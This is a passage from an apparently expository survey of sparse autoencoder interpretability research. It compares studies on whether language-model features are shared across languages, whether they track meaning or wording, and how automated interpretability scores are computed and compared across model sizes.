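As a control, Bogdanov and Huang swapped in features from a different math problem and found that, in Gemma, this disrupted the model about as much as using the same problem. They explain that Gemma's SAEs share around 90% of their features whatever the problem is. The high overlap across languages therefore doesn't show that Gemma represents math in an unusually language-agnostic way. Unrelated-text baselines are meant to detect this kind of sharing, which doesn't depend on content. In Karne's study, which used Google's SAEs, unrelated sentences had only about 23% of their features in common, so the 90% figure probably comes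 from the new SAEs or the narrow range of text, not from Gemma 3 itself.

The SAE's training objective can also change the result. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of SAEs with an extra reward for representing the same problem with similar features in different languages. This raised sharing from 11–62% to 16–67% in Qwen3 1.7B and from 13–51% to 24–69% in the 4B model, even though the models themselves had not changed. At every layer tested, the new shared features were more interchangeable in Qwen but less interchangeable in Gemma.

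### Features that belong to one language

A model can share many features across languages and still need to track which language it is reading or writing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had features for opening quotation marks in particular languages. The evidence from Gemma 2 shows no obvious change in language-specific features as models grow, although we might expect them to become rarer or less important if larger models shared more.

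Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for features specific to one language in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same sentences in ten languages through each model. For every feature, they took its average activation in one language and subtracted its average in the other nine. For most languages, this difference was far larger for one feature than for any other, and the results were similar in all three models.

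Removing the directions of a language's top two features made the models much worse at predicting text in that language and had much less effect on other languages. The features responded to context as well as to individual words. In Gemma 2 2B, a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence activated the Spanish feature more strongly than the same noun on its own.

Deng and colleagues then used these features to control a model's output. They added a vector that pushes the model towards another language, but only on tokens where the original language's top two features were active. The method worked about equally well at both sizes. Averaged over nine languages, the 2B model continued the text in the intended language 88.5% of the time, and the 9B model 88.1%. But Deng and colleagues selected only the most language-specific features, so their results don't show what fraction of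 each model's features are language-specific.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, counted the shared and language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, using EleutherAI's SAEs trained on the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. They considered only features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. They counted a feature as specific to one language if every other language activated it less than half as often.

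Of about two million features across all layers, 540 were specific to one language and 503 were shared by two or more. Where they appeared depended on how widely they were shared:

| Languages sharing the feature (of 15) | Where most of these features are |
|---|---|
| 1 | Middle to late layers |
| 2–8 | Middle to late layers |
| 9–15 | Early to middle layers |

When the researchers suppressed the features shared by all 15 languages, the model became worse at predicting text in every language. At the strongest setting, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 10% (English) to 26% (Bulgarian and Turkish). Suppressing a single language's features mainly affected that language.

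The 10% threshold excludes almost every feature for a particular concept, so these counts don't measure how many concepts share a feature across languages. A feature for dogs is active on far fewer than 10% of tokens, even if it responds to dogs in all 15 languages. The features that pass are more likely to represent grammar, punctuation or the general style of a text.

Andrylie and colleagues also found that language-specific features were similarly concentrated in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Comparing the raw counts would not have shown much, because the 9B model's dictionaries were twice as wide. But the similar location suggests that the separation into languages happens at about the same stage regardless of size.

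### Does a recurring feature do the same job?

Overlap scores count features that are active in two languages, whether or not the model uses them for the same purpose. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by looking for features that start a translation. Earlier work by Wu and colleagues had studied such features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using English prompts and English source texts. Nguyen and colleagues varied the language of the instructions, the source text and the translation, using 16k-wide SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B.

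They first searched for features in four settings, such as translating Chinese into Japanese with instructions in Chinese. A feature qualified if it was often active where the translation begins and if switching it off changed the model's internal state in a consistent direction. In each model, 22 features qualified in all four settings, and the equal counts are a coincidence.

The researchers then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero and measured translation quality with COMET, an automated score. In each model, only one of the 22 features consistently improved translations when doubled and worsened them when set to zero. The effects of the other 21 were mostly small or inconsistent.

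Each model had one successful feature, which was tested in 23 settings, including some with no English. Amplifying it improved Gemma 2's translations in every setting, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. It improved Gemma 3's by up to 2.5 points in every setting except Arabic to English with Arabic instructions. Gemma 3 had less room to improve, since its normal translations already scored 8 to 18 points higher than Gemma 2's in almost every setting.

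Both models therefore have a feature that is language-agnostic in the demanding sense that it has the same effect in many languages. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, because the 4B model also belongs to a newer generation and Google trained it on more multilingual text. But Nguyen and colleagues found such a feature in the smaller model too, so a small model trained mostly in English can still develop one.

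The other 21 features suggest that measuring only overlap can mislead, since two models could have equal overlap while one used far more of its shared features for the same purpose in each language. The 21 features may still be useful, though, because Nguyen and colleagues tested only their effect on translation. The result also depended on the SAE. In a preliminary test on Gemma 3, SAEs with a low L0 gave only four features with consistent effects, roughly a tenth as many as SAEs with a high L0. Karne's comparison of model sizes used SAEs with a low L0.

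### Why Anthropic's result and the open results differ

The studies mostly agree that sharing is greatest in the early to middle layers. Anthropic found the most in the middle layers, Karne found a peak in the lower-middle layers of Gemma 3 27B, and in Llama 3.2 1B the most widely shared features were in the early and middle layers. In the two Qwen models, however, sharing kept rising almost to the output.

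The Qwen result may be due to the task. The researchers compared tokens near the end of a math solution, where the model is about to give the same number in every language. The most consistently shared features included ones that responded to punctuation at the end of a sentence and to the verb that introduces the answer. In ordinary text, the next word differs between languages, so the last layers have to specialize.

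The disagreement about size is harder to resolve, but sharing may rise steeply in very small models and then level off. Karne's smallest model had a billion parameters, and Anthropic's unnamed smaller model might have been below the size where sharing levels off. Adding Gemma 3 270M to Karne's comparison could help test this.

Training could also produce the difference. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model with about a billion parameters, through its pretraining. Languages came to share more of the features that mattered most for grammar tasks, even though the model's size was fixed. Sharing was highest among languages with the same alphabet, such as English, French and Spanish, and lower for Arabic and Hindi, which were also rarer in the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the share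 of English in the training text and found that the mix of languages also matters. If Anthropic's smaller model had seen much less Chinese than Haiku, its features for Chinese might have overlapped less with those for other languages for that reason alone.

The dictionaries could have biased the result in either direction. If Haiku's dictionary was wider, that would have lowered Haiku's overlap and hidden part of its advantage, unless a higher L0 compensated. If the dictionary was too narrow for Haiku's many concepts, it could have exaggerated the advantage.

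The use of cross-layer transcoders may matter most. An SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct the whole activation vector at a layer, including information from earlier layers, such as the language of the text. A transcoder represents only what the MLP blocks compute. If a middle layer works out the meaning of a sentence and leaves the information about its language unchanged, the SAE would need language-specific features at that layer but the transcoder would not, so the transcoder's features would overlap more between languages. Larger models may do more of this language-independent computation in their middle layers while carrying at least as much information about the language. In that case, sharing would rise with size in transcoders but hardly at all in SAEs.

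Gemma Scope 2 could be used to test this explanation, because it has both SAEs and transcoders for every size of Gemma 3. A researcher could run the same English, French and Chinese paragraphs through each model and measure the overlap in SAE features and in transcoder features, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. If only the transcoder overlap rose with model size, Anthropic's choice of method would probably explain much of the disagreement. If neither rose, the more likely causes would be the training of Anthropic's two models, their dictionaries, or Anthropic's smaller model being much smaller than any Gemma 3 model.

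## Within one language, do features in larger models follow meaning more than wording?

Translation changes the words, the grammar and sometimes the alphabet at once, so comparing texts within one language is a narrower test of whether a feature responds to meaning or wording. The evidence so far suggests that larger Gemma models have fewer features tied to a single word, but it doesn't show that their other features follow meaning. The paraphrase test in Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* showed a similar pattern at all three sizes of Gemma 3, with no reported rise as the models got larger.

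### A comparison that seems to favor the larger model

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, compares GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) with Gemma 2 9B, which is about 70 times as large. It uses 241 sets of matched texts, most of which express one idea in three forms, such as "3^2", "Three squared" and "Three to the power of two".

For each form, the post finds specialist features, which are active on that form but rarely on texts about other subjects. It then compares the top five specialists for different forms of the same topic. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.151 in GPT-2 and 0.181 in Gemma. Two lists of five have an overlap of 0.11 (1/9) if they share one feature and 0.25 (2/8) if they share two. So in both models, the forms shared between one and two specialists on average, and the models differed by a fraction of one feature.

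The result for the 20 most active features looks very different. Different forms of a topic shared 18.9% of them in GPT-2 and 60.3% in Gemma. This could mean that the larger model's features depend much less on wording, but Gemma's SAEs also activated roughly 7% to 38% of their dictionary on a text, compared with about 1% for GPT-2's, and dense activation raises the overlap between any two texts. The post reports the top-20 overlap only for forms of the same topic, so there is no baseline from unrelated texts.

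It does have one for another measure, the cosine similarity between the full lists of feature activations:

| Model | Same topic, different form | Different topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.503 | 0.137 | 0.366 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.825 | 0.695 | 0.130 |

Gemma has the higher similarity but the smaller margin over its baseline. The post attributes the small margin to dense activation, which is plausible, but the same density could explain the 60.3%. Gemma also does better on a third measure, how tightly texts cluster by topic rather than by form, so the ranking depends on the measure.

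None of these numbers can be attributed to model size, because the two models also come from different companies, were trained on different text, and have SAEs with different designs. The post counts a feature as active on a text if its strength is at least 5.0, and it uses this threshold for both models even though their activation strengths may not be on the same scale. One of its categories compares French, Spanish and German phrases, which tests translation.

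### Which words a feature favors

Comparing two sizes of Gemma 2 removes many of these problems. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined features without running any text through the models. The model turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary by normalizing it and multiplying by a matrix *W*<sub>U</sub>, so the same calculation on a feature's decoder direction **d** alone shows which next tokens the feature favors:

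$$\boldsymbol{\ell} = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d})\,W_U$$

One feature in Gemma 2 9B, for example, favors *freezer*, *ice*, *chilled*, *cold* and *frozen*. When Liu and Deng switched off features in the 9B model that, like this one, favor a coherent set of tokens, the top token's score typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with less than 0.05 for other features of similar size.

They used three measures to decide whether a feature's favored tokens belong together. String similarity compares the spelling of the top ten tokens, two at a time. It divides the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one token into the other by the length of the longer token, then subtracts the result from 1. *Cold* becomes *coldest* with three added letters, so their similarity is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. *Cold* and *frozen* score only 0.17. Embedding similarity is the cosine similarity between the vectors the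 model assigns to the ten tokens. Entropy measures how evenly the feature's preference is spread over its top 100 tokens, from 0 if the feature favors only one token to 4.6 if it favors all 100 equally.

These are the values for the median feature about two thirds of the way through each model:

| Measure | Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| String similarity | 0.157 | 0.195 |
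| Embedding similarity | 0.292 | 0.332 |
| Entropy | 0.612 | 0.550 |

In the larger model, the favored tokens are more alike and the preference is a little more concentrated. But the largest relative change, 24%, is in string similarity, which measures similarity in spelling. If features were moving from wording to meaning, we would expect the favored tokens to become less alike in spelling while staying close in meaning, as with *cold* and *frozen*. The rise in embedding similarity isn't conclusive evidence of a shift toward meaning, because a model also tends to give *cold* and *Cold* similar vectors.

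Embedding similarity is an imperfect measure of meaning. A feature that favors *your* and its equivalents in languages such as Thai and Korean scores 0.36, lower than the freezer feature's 0.42, although its tokens are much closer to being synonyms. The measure also depends on how each model arranges its vocabulary. The median for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.09, though its string similarity is almost the same as Gemma 2 2B's.

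Liu and Deng made a similar calculation for the tokens that activate a feature, using the encoder instead of the decoder. In the early layers, string similarity was nearly equal in the two models (0.149 and 0.153), while embedding similarity rose from 0.282 in the smaller model to 0.348 in the 9B model. This is closer to what we would expect if features shifted towards meaning. But the same gap would also appear if all tokens had more similar vectors in the 9B model, and ruling that out would require a baseline of randomly chosen tokens.

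Liu and Deng used these medians as cut-offs, not as findings about model size, and called a feature semantic if it beat the median on all three measures. Averaged over layers, 24.0% of features passed in the 2B model and 25.6% in the 9B model. Because each model had its own cut-offs, the two percentages would probably be close even if the larger model's features were quite different. Applying the 2B model's cut-offs to both models would be a better test.

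Liu and Deng also use "semantic" more broadly than a study of abstraction would. To check their labels, they asked a language model whether a feature's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Under the instructions, words on one subject qualified, such as *Alaska*, *Anchorage* and *Juneau*, but so did one word in different capitalizations, such as *pull*, *Pull* and *PULL*, so a feature can pass without being abstract.

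At both sizes, the share of features that passed was high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the output. Features in the middle layers are the least tied to particular tokens, which fits the finding that feature sharing between languages usually peaks there.

One comparison in the study did use the same cut-offs for both models. Liu and Deng counted features that would direct more than 95% of their attention to ten other features in at least one attention head of the next layer. Such features help move information between tokens, whatever words they favor. They made up 39.5% of the dictionary in the 2B model and 53.8% in the 9B model. But the 9B model has 16 attention heads per layer and the 2B model has 8, so each feature had twice as many chances to qualify.

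### Features that respond to a single word

Another approach is to count the least abstract features, those that respond to just one word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* looked at the 20 tokens on which each feature was most active. It counted a feature as single-word if at least 60% of those tokens were the same complete word, ignoring capitalization and endings, and if the feature's strongest activation was well above the next.

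With 16k dictionaries, the rate was 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. This is one of the few measures of abstraction applied to two sizes of one family, and the difference is in the expected direction. But these rates amount to only about 77 and 23 features, because the paper divides the number of such features in the whole model by the width of a single layer's dictionary.

Dictionary width probably explains little of the drop. In GPT-2 Small, the rate rose from 0.8% to 1.48% as the expansion factor went from 4 to 32, roughly in proportion to the expansion factor raised to the power 0.3. In Gemma, the expansion factor is 7.1 for the 2B model and 4.6 for the 9B model. If the same relationship holds there, this difference would lower the rate by about 12%, while the actual drop was 70%.

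The choice of detector matters more. The paper also identified single-word features by how closely a feature's direction matched the model's vector for one token. This gave between 51 and 157 features per layer in the 2B model and between 42 and 157 in the 9B model. The method selects only features above the 99th percentile of their layer, which limits it to about 164 in a 16k dictionary and makes it unsuitable for detecting a change with model size.

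A study should count conceptual features directly, because single-word features can become rarer without conceptual features becoming more common. In the paper's fitted trends across GPT-2 Small and the two Gemma models, both kinds became rarer with size, though conceptual features did so more slowly, and the share of polysemantic features stayed about the same. The fit has only three points, one from another model family, so it is weak evidence of any trend.

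*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a rubric that could be used to test whether features follow meaning or wording. A language model reads ten typical texts on which a feature is strongly active and assigns one of three levels. Level 0 means no rule covers at least six of the texts. Level 1 means a rule about the surface of the text, such as an exact word, a fixed phrase or punctuation, explains at least eight. Level 2 means a concept is the best explanation for at least six. A feature counts as conceptual only if it reaches level 2 and no surface rule would be enough. Applying the rubric to matched SAEs for several sizes of Gemma 3 would give the share of conceptual features at each size.

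### Features that need more than a word

A feature can depend on wording even if it doesn't depend on any single word. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested for this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), using the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B and 12B and 16k dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2. At each of three layers, they picked the 100 features that best separated written-out reasoning from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature into ordinary text. They classified a feature as context-dependent if this had almost no effect on it.

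They used two collections of reasoning, one of difficult math problems and one of general questions. They tested the same layer numbers in both models, which correspond to different relative depths:

| Gemma 3 model | Layer | Relative depth | Context-dependent, math | Context-dependent, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17 | 53% | 10 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| 4B | 22 | 68% | 10 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
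| 4B | 27 | 82% | 11 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| 12B | 17 | 38% | 21 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| 12B | 22 | 48% | 55 of 100 | 44 of 100 |
| 12B | 27 | 58% | 25 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

The fairest comparison is between layer 17 of the 4B model and layers 22 and 27 of the 12B model, which are just before and after it in relative depth. The larger model has more context-dependent features on both collections, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the two 12B layers differ by 30 features on math. The 12B model's dictionary is also smaller relative to its activation vector (expansion factor 4.3 against 6.4), which may leave less room for features tied to particular words.

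Ma and colleagues then checked whether the context-dependent features followed the reasoning itself. They had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, write texts that activated a feature without containing reasoning, and paraphrase reasoning so that the meaning stayed the same but the feature switched off. They tested up to 20 features per layer and collection. All 91 features from the 4B model and all 117 from the 12B model failed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

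The larger model's features were harder to trigger with isolated words, but they still depended on phrasing. The test was strict, since a few counterexamples could disqualify a feature, and it covered only features chosen for their link to reasoning. A feature for dogs might respond much more consistently to paraphrases.

Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why SAEs may favor wording at any size. Suppose that an activation has a fixed part of strength *a*, caused by a recurring cue such as the word "wait", and a varying part of typical strength *b*, spread over *m* dimensions because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, an ideal SAE keeps the cue at strength *a* − λ/2. For the varying part, the average squared strength that it keeps is at most

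$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue keeps 75% of its strength. The varying part keeps at most 48% of its squared strength if it is spread over 16 dimensions, and at most 1.4% if it is spread over 100. This is because representing a small component increases the sparsity penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, though not for the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. If larger models spread an idea over more dimensions, their SAEs could miss more of it, and the models would look less abstract than they are.

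### Evidence from probes

Linear probes avoid this problem because they need no dictionary. A linear probe is a classifier that learns one direction in a model's activations, such as one that separates true statements from false ones. If a probe trained on statements about one subject also works on statements about another, the direction probably reflects something more general than wording.

Marks and Tegmark ran this test in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), on versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on one set of simple statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and checked whether the probes worked on other sets. They concluded that language models represent truth along a line "at sufficient scale". This is direct evidence for growing abstraction within one family, although the models are now old and truth is only one concept.

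*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found a general direction for truth in models with 7 to 13 billion parameters from several families, including Gemma and Llama, so such a direction doesn't require a 70-billion-parameter model. Earlier probes often failed on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". The paper attributes this to a second direction, which reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on positive statements mixes the two directions. A probe that fails to generalize in a small model may therefore have had too narrow a training set.

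## Are features in larger models more monosemantic?

Monosemanticity is a separate property from abstraction. Researchers usually estimate it with automated interpretability scores, for which one language model describes a feature and another tests the description. Published scores cover models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, but the studies used different dictionaries, layers, judges and kinds of score, so the numbers do not form a trend with size. The closest to a controlled comparison is Karne's test of feature labels on three sizes of Gemma 3, which mostly measures whether the labels remain accurate in other languages.

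### How researchers score a feature

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open tool that works in three steps:

1. Run a large sample of text through the model and its SAE and record where each feature is active. The team used 10 million tokens.
2. Show a language model some of the texts that activate a feature and ask for a short description. Here, Llama 3.1 70B saw 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked.
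3. Give only the description to a scoring model, which must separate other texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. For each feature, the team used 100 of each kind and took the activating texts evenly from all strengths, weak to strong.

The score is the fraction of texts that the scoring model classifies correctly. If it accepts 70 of the 100 activating texts and rejects 82 of the 100 non-activating texts, the score is 152/200, or 0.76. Random guessing gives about 0.5.

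The tool offers two main versions of the third step. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether a whole text activates the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing scores agreed better with human ratings of the same descriptions (rank correlation of 0.69, versus 0.59 for detection).

Fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply for the same feature. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, which the describing model linked to verbs that introduce additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The description was good enough for recognizing the marked verbs but too vague for predicting which sentences would activate the feature.

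Simulation, an older method, has the scoring model predict the feature's strength on every token and correlates the predictions with the real values. It costs at least five times as much as the other two methods.

### What a score mixes together

A low score can mean that the feature responds to unrelated things, that its description is poor, or that the scoring model used the description badly. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature for food, especially leftovers. When the describing model was given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it wrote something vague about prepositions and articles, and the feature scored 0.57 on fuzzing. When it was given only the strongest examples, its description mentioned food, and the same feature scored 0.89.

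A polysemantic feature can also score very well if its description is long enough to cover everything the feature responds to. Another feature in the same model responded to buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, and to "buff" and "Buffy". A description that mentioned only buffers scored 0.80 on fuzzing, and one that listed both groups scored 0.95.

Fuzzing scores also depend on which models write and score the descriptions. Replacing Llama 3.1 70B with the 8B version in either role lowered the median score from 0.76 to 0.70. Descriptions written by people scored 0.75, so better descriptions probably wouldn't have raised the score much on this test.

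The test is fairly easy because the texts that do not activate a feature are chosen at random. The description "borders" will separate texts about borders from random texts even if the feature responds only to borders between two particular countries. Paulo and colleagues note that many published descriptions do not distinguish a feature from its close neighbors.

Scores may also fall as models grow, even if their features stay equally monosemantic, because some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by what activates them. One Gemma 2 9B feature promotes words related to reputation. It is active wherever such words are likely to come next, and those contexts are hard to summarize. Its detection score was only 0.6. To predict where such a feature is active, a scoring model must partly reproduce the larger model's reasoning, which Paulo and colleagues expect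 to be harder when that model is very capable.

### Do wider dictionaries score better?

Paulo and colleagues compared dictionaries and neurons in two models, with Llama 3.1 70B as both describer and scorer. These are median scores:

| What they scored | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with random, untrained directions | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
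| Gemma 2 9B, 16k SAE | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131k SAE | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262k SAE | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The widest Gemma dictionary scores best, and L0 is probably not the reason. Across layers, L0 ranges from 32 to 69 for the 16k SAEs and from 30 to 66 for the 131k ones, and at layer 20 the two are almost equal (36 and 34). But the gain is small compared with the spread between features. A quarter of the 131k features scored below 0.67 on fuzzing, and a quarter scored above 0.86.

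The wider dictionary may also have had an advantage, because the comparison leaves out a larger share of its features. A feature can't be scored without texts that activate it. On average, 15% of the wider dictionary's features never activated on the 10 million tokens, and another 15% activated no more than 200 times. In the 16k dictionary, only about 10% were that rare.

The 0.55 baseline comes from an untrained SAE attached to a trained language model. It measures how well descriptions of arbitrary directions score, not how well descriptions of an untrained language model's features would score. Heap and colleagues (2025), whom Puri and colleagues cite, titled their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. If that is right, a comparison of model sizes also needs an untrained copy of each model as a control.

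Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, found the opposite effect of width. They took 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and used GPT-4o mini to compute four scores:

- Clarity measures whether new texts written from the description activate the feature more than ordinary texts do.
- Responsiveness measures whether natural texts that contain the concept activate the feature more strongly than texts that do not.
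- Purity measures whether the strongest activations occur only on texts that contain the concept.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's strength makes the model write more about the concept.

| Descriptions and width | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own, 16k | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| The team's own, 65k | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
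| Neuronpedia's, 16k | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia's, 65k | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The 65k dictionary did worse on every score. Puri and colleagues suggest that its features represent finer distinctions, which are harder to put into words. That would help explain why clarity, which depends heavily on precise wording, fell most. One feature, for instance, responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described only as "belt", and texts about belts would not activate it.

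Of the four metrics, purity is the closest to monosemanticity, and it fell by only 0.03 or 0.04. Better descriptions of the same 16k features raised it by 0.09, so description quality affected purity more than width did. The choice of describing model had an even larger effect, with purity at 0.35 when Llama 3.2 1B wrote the descriptions and 0.73 when GPT-4o did.

The two studies need not contradict each other, because fuzzing measures how well a model recognizes a feature's activations, while clarity measures how well it produces texts that cause them. Paulo and colleagues also studied a larger model and a wider dictionary. But whether a wider dictionary raises or lowers the score evidently depends on the test.

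### Checks on the published SAEs

The teams that released the main open SAEs also checked how interpretable the features were. Each used its own method, and most wanted to compare SAE designs rather than language models.

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues relied on an earlier study of Gemma 2 9B by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Five people looked at examples from each feature's full range of activation and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was mostly monosemantic. They gave 405 ratings, five for each of 81 SAEs, and rated the JumpReLU design about as highly as two others. In an automated version, Gemini Flash described 1,000 features per SAE and predicted how strongly each would activate on each token. It predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions, without seeing the activation values again, so a good score does not show that a description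 works on new text. Even an untrained SAE scored clearly above zero.

Lieberum and colleagues published no such scores for Gemma 2 2B or 27B. Comparing model sizes by repeating the human study on them would take more ratings than the original, in which only 135 of the 405 ratings were for JumpReLU SAEs. If people judged half of the features monosemantic, the margin of error on 135 ratings would be about 8 percentage points. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two model sizes would take about 400 ratings per model.

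In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rate the pattern in the 20 texts that most strongly activated each feature, from 1 (none discernible) to 5 (clear, with no exceptions). They found no significant difference between their TopK SAEs and ordinary ReLU ones. They also checked some of the features by hand and found about 10% uninterpretable. They did not try to separate ratings of 2 to 5, so the other 90% includes features with only a loose theme.

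For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues tested whether a language model could use a feature's description to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. They reported scores for only one of the five models, Gemma 3 1B, the second smallest. Features that were active less often were slightly more interpretable. At equal expansion factor and L0, a larger model's features are active less often, so they might score a little higher for that reason alone.

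These are the conditions behind each set of results:

| Model | SAE width | L0 | Layers | Judge | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | several | several | four | a language model | sorting texts by description |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16k and 65k | one SAE per width | 20 | GPT-4o mini | clarity, purity and two others |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32k | 50 (TopK) | 7, 15 and 23 | GPT-4o, with a human check | rating of the strongest texts |
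| Gemma 2 9B | 131k | near 20, 75 and 150 | 9, 20 and 31 | five people | yes, maybe or no |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131k | several | 9, 20 and 31 | Gemini Flash | correlation with real strengths |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16k and 131k | 30 to 69 | several | Llama 3.1 70B | fuzzing and detection |

None of these studies scored several sizes of one family under the same protocol. The 2B model's purity of 0.69 can't be compared directly with the 9B model's fuzzing score of 0.76, because purity summarizes how well a feature's strength ranks texts, while the fuzzing score is the accuracy of a scoring model.

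Even on the same measure, models can differ substantially for reasons other than size. Paulo and colleagues used one protocol for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are almost equally big, and the best SAEs for the two differed by 0.05 on fuzzing, more than the difference between 16k and 131k features in Gemma. The Llama SAE was trained with a different team's recipe, and the paper gives its width as 262k in the results and 65k in an appendix. Any effect of model size would have to be distinguished from differences like these.

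### An earlier result about neurons

The method was first used on neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 and then score the descriptions by simulation. They reported that the technique worked less well on larger models, possibly because later layers were harder to explain. SAE features may behave differently from neurons, so this result does not show that interpretability in general declines with size.

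A model's design fixes how many neurons it has, so a larger model that learns many more concepts may have to pack more of them into each neuron. Researchers can make an SAE's dictionary as wide as their compute allows. So neurons could become more polysemantic as models grow, while the features of a wide enough SAE stay just as monosemantic.

Neurons also tend to be active at some level on almost every token, so Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active ones. When they counted 256, the Gemma neurons' fuzzing score fell from 0.62 to 0.59.

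Their results for the two models show that neuron scores are a poor guide to SAE scores. Llama's neurons were harder to interpret than Gemma's (0.55 against 0.62) and no easier than arbitrary directions, yet Llama's SAE features scored higher than Gemma's. A decline in GPT-2's neuron scores is therefore weak evidence about the SAE features of larger Gemma models.

Puri and colleagues found more mixed results in Gemma 2 2B. SAE features had higher purity than neurons (0.69 against 0.61), as we would expect if they were more monosemantic, but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Neuron purity was also much lower at layer 12 (0.43) than at layer 20 (0.61), though the team had tuned its description method on layer 20, which may account for part of that gap. In an earlier set of descriptions for Llama neurons, the 10% with the best simulation scores had worse purity than average. Simulation scores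 like OpenAI's can therefore be high for polysemantic neurons.

### Do labels overstate monosemanticity?

A label such as "Olympic athletes" makes a feature seem to represent exactly one concept. Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tested whether such labels still describe their features when the same sentence appears in another form.

For Gemma 3 27B, Karne picked features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, using the sentence set from the overlap experiment. Labels for these features came from Neuronpedia, where Claude Sonnet had written them from the strongest examples. Another Claude model discarded the third of the labels that did not describe content, such as labels about punctuation. Karne then counted how often the remaining features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

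| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, average of both alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 21.0% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 24.1% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 30.1% |

At the deepest layer, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as English. They missed Serbian written in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same words in Latin script. The "Olympic athletes" feature was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

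The fourfold gap is probably somewhat overstated. Karne selected the features because they responded to the English and Russian versions, which favors rewordings in those languages over Serbian. The gap was also much smaller at layer 16, about 1.4 times.

A feature that misses Serbian could still be monosemantic, with a label that doesn't specify which languages it covers. The misses are evidence of poor sensitivity rather than poor specificity.

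A manual check of 60 misses bears more directly on specificity. Karne compared each feature's label with its strongest examples and with the sentence it had missed. The label fitted the strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences, and clearly present in 42%. In the 25 cases where the concept was absent, the feature had still been active on the English and Russian versions of the sentence, so it was responding to something the label did not mention. For example, a feature labelled "historical events" had responded to a sentence about a photographer who died in a hospital.

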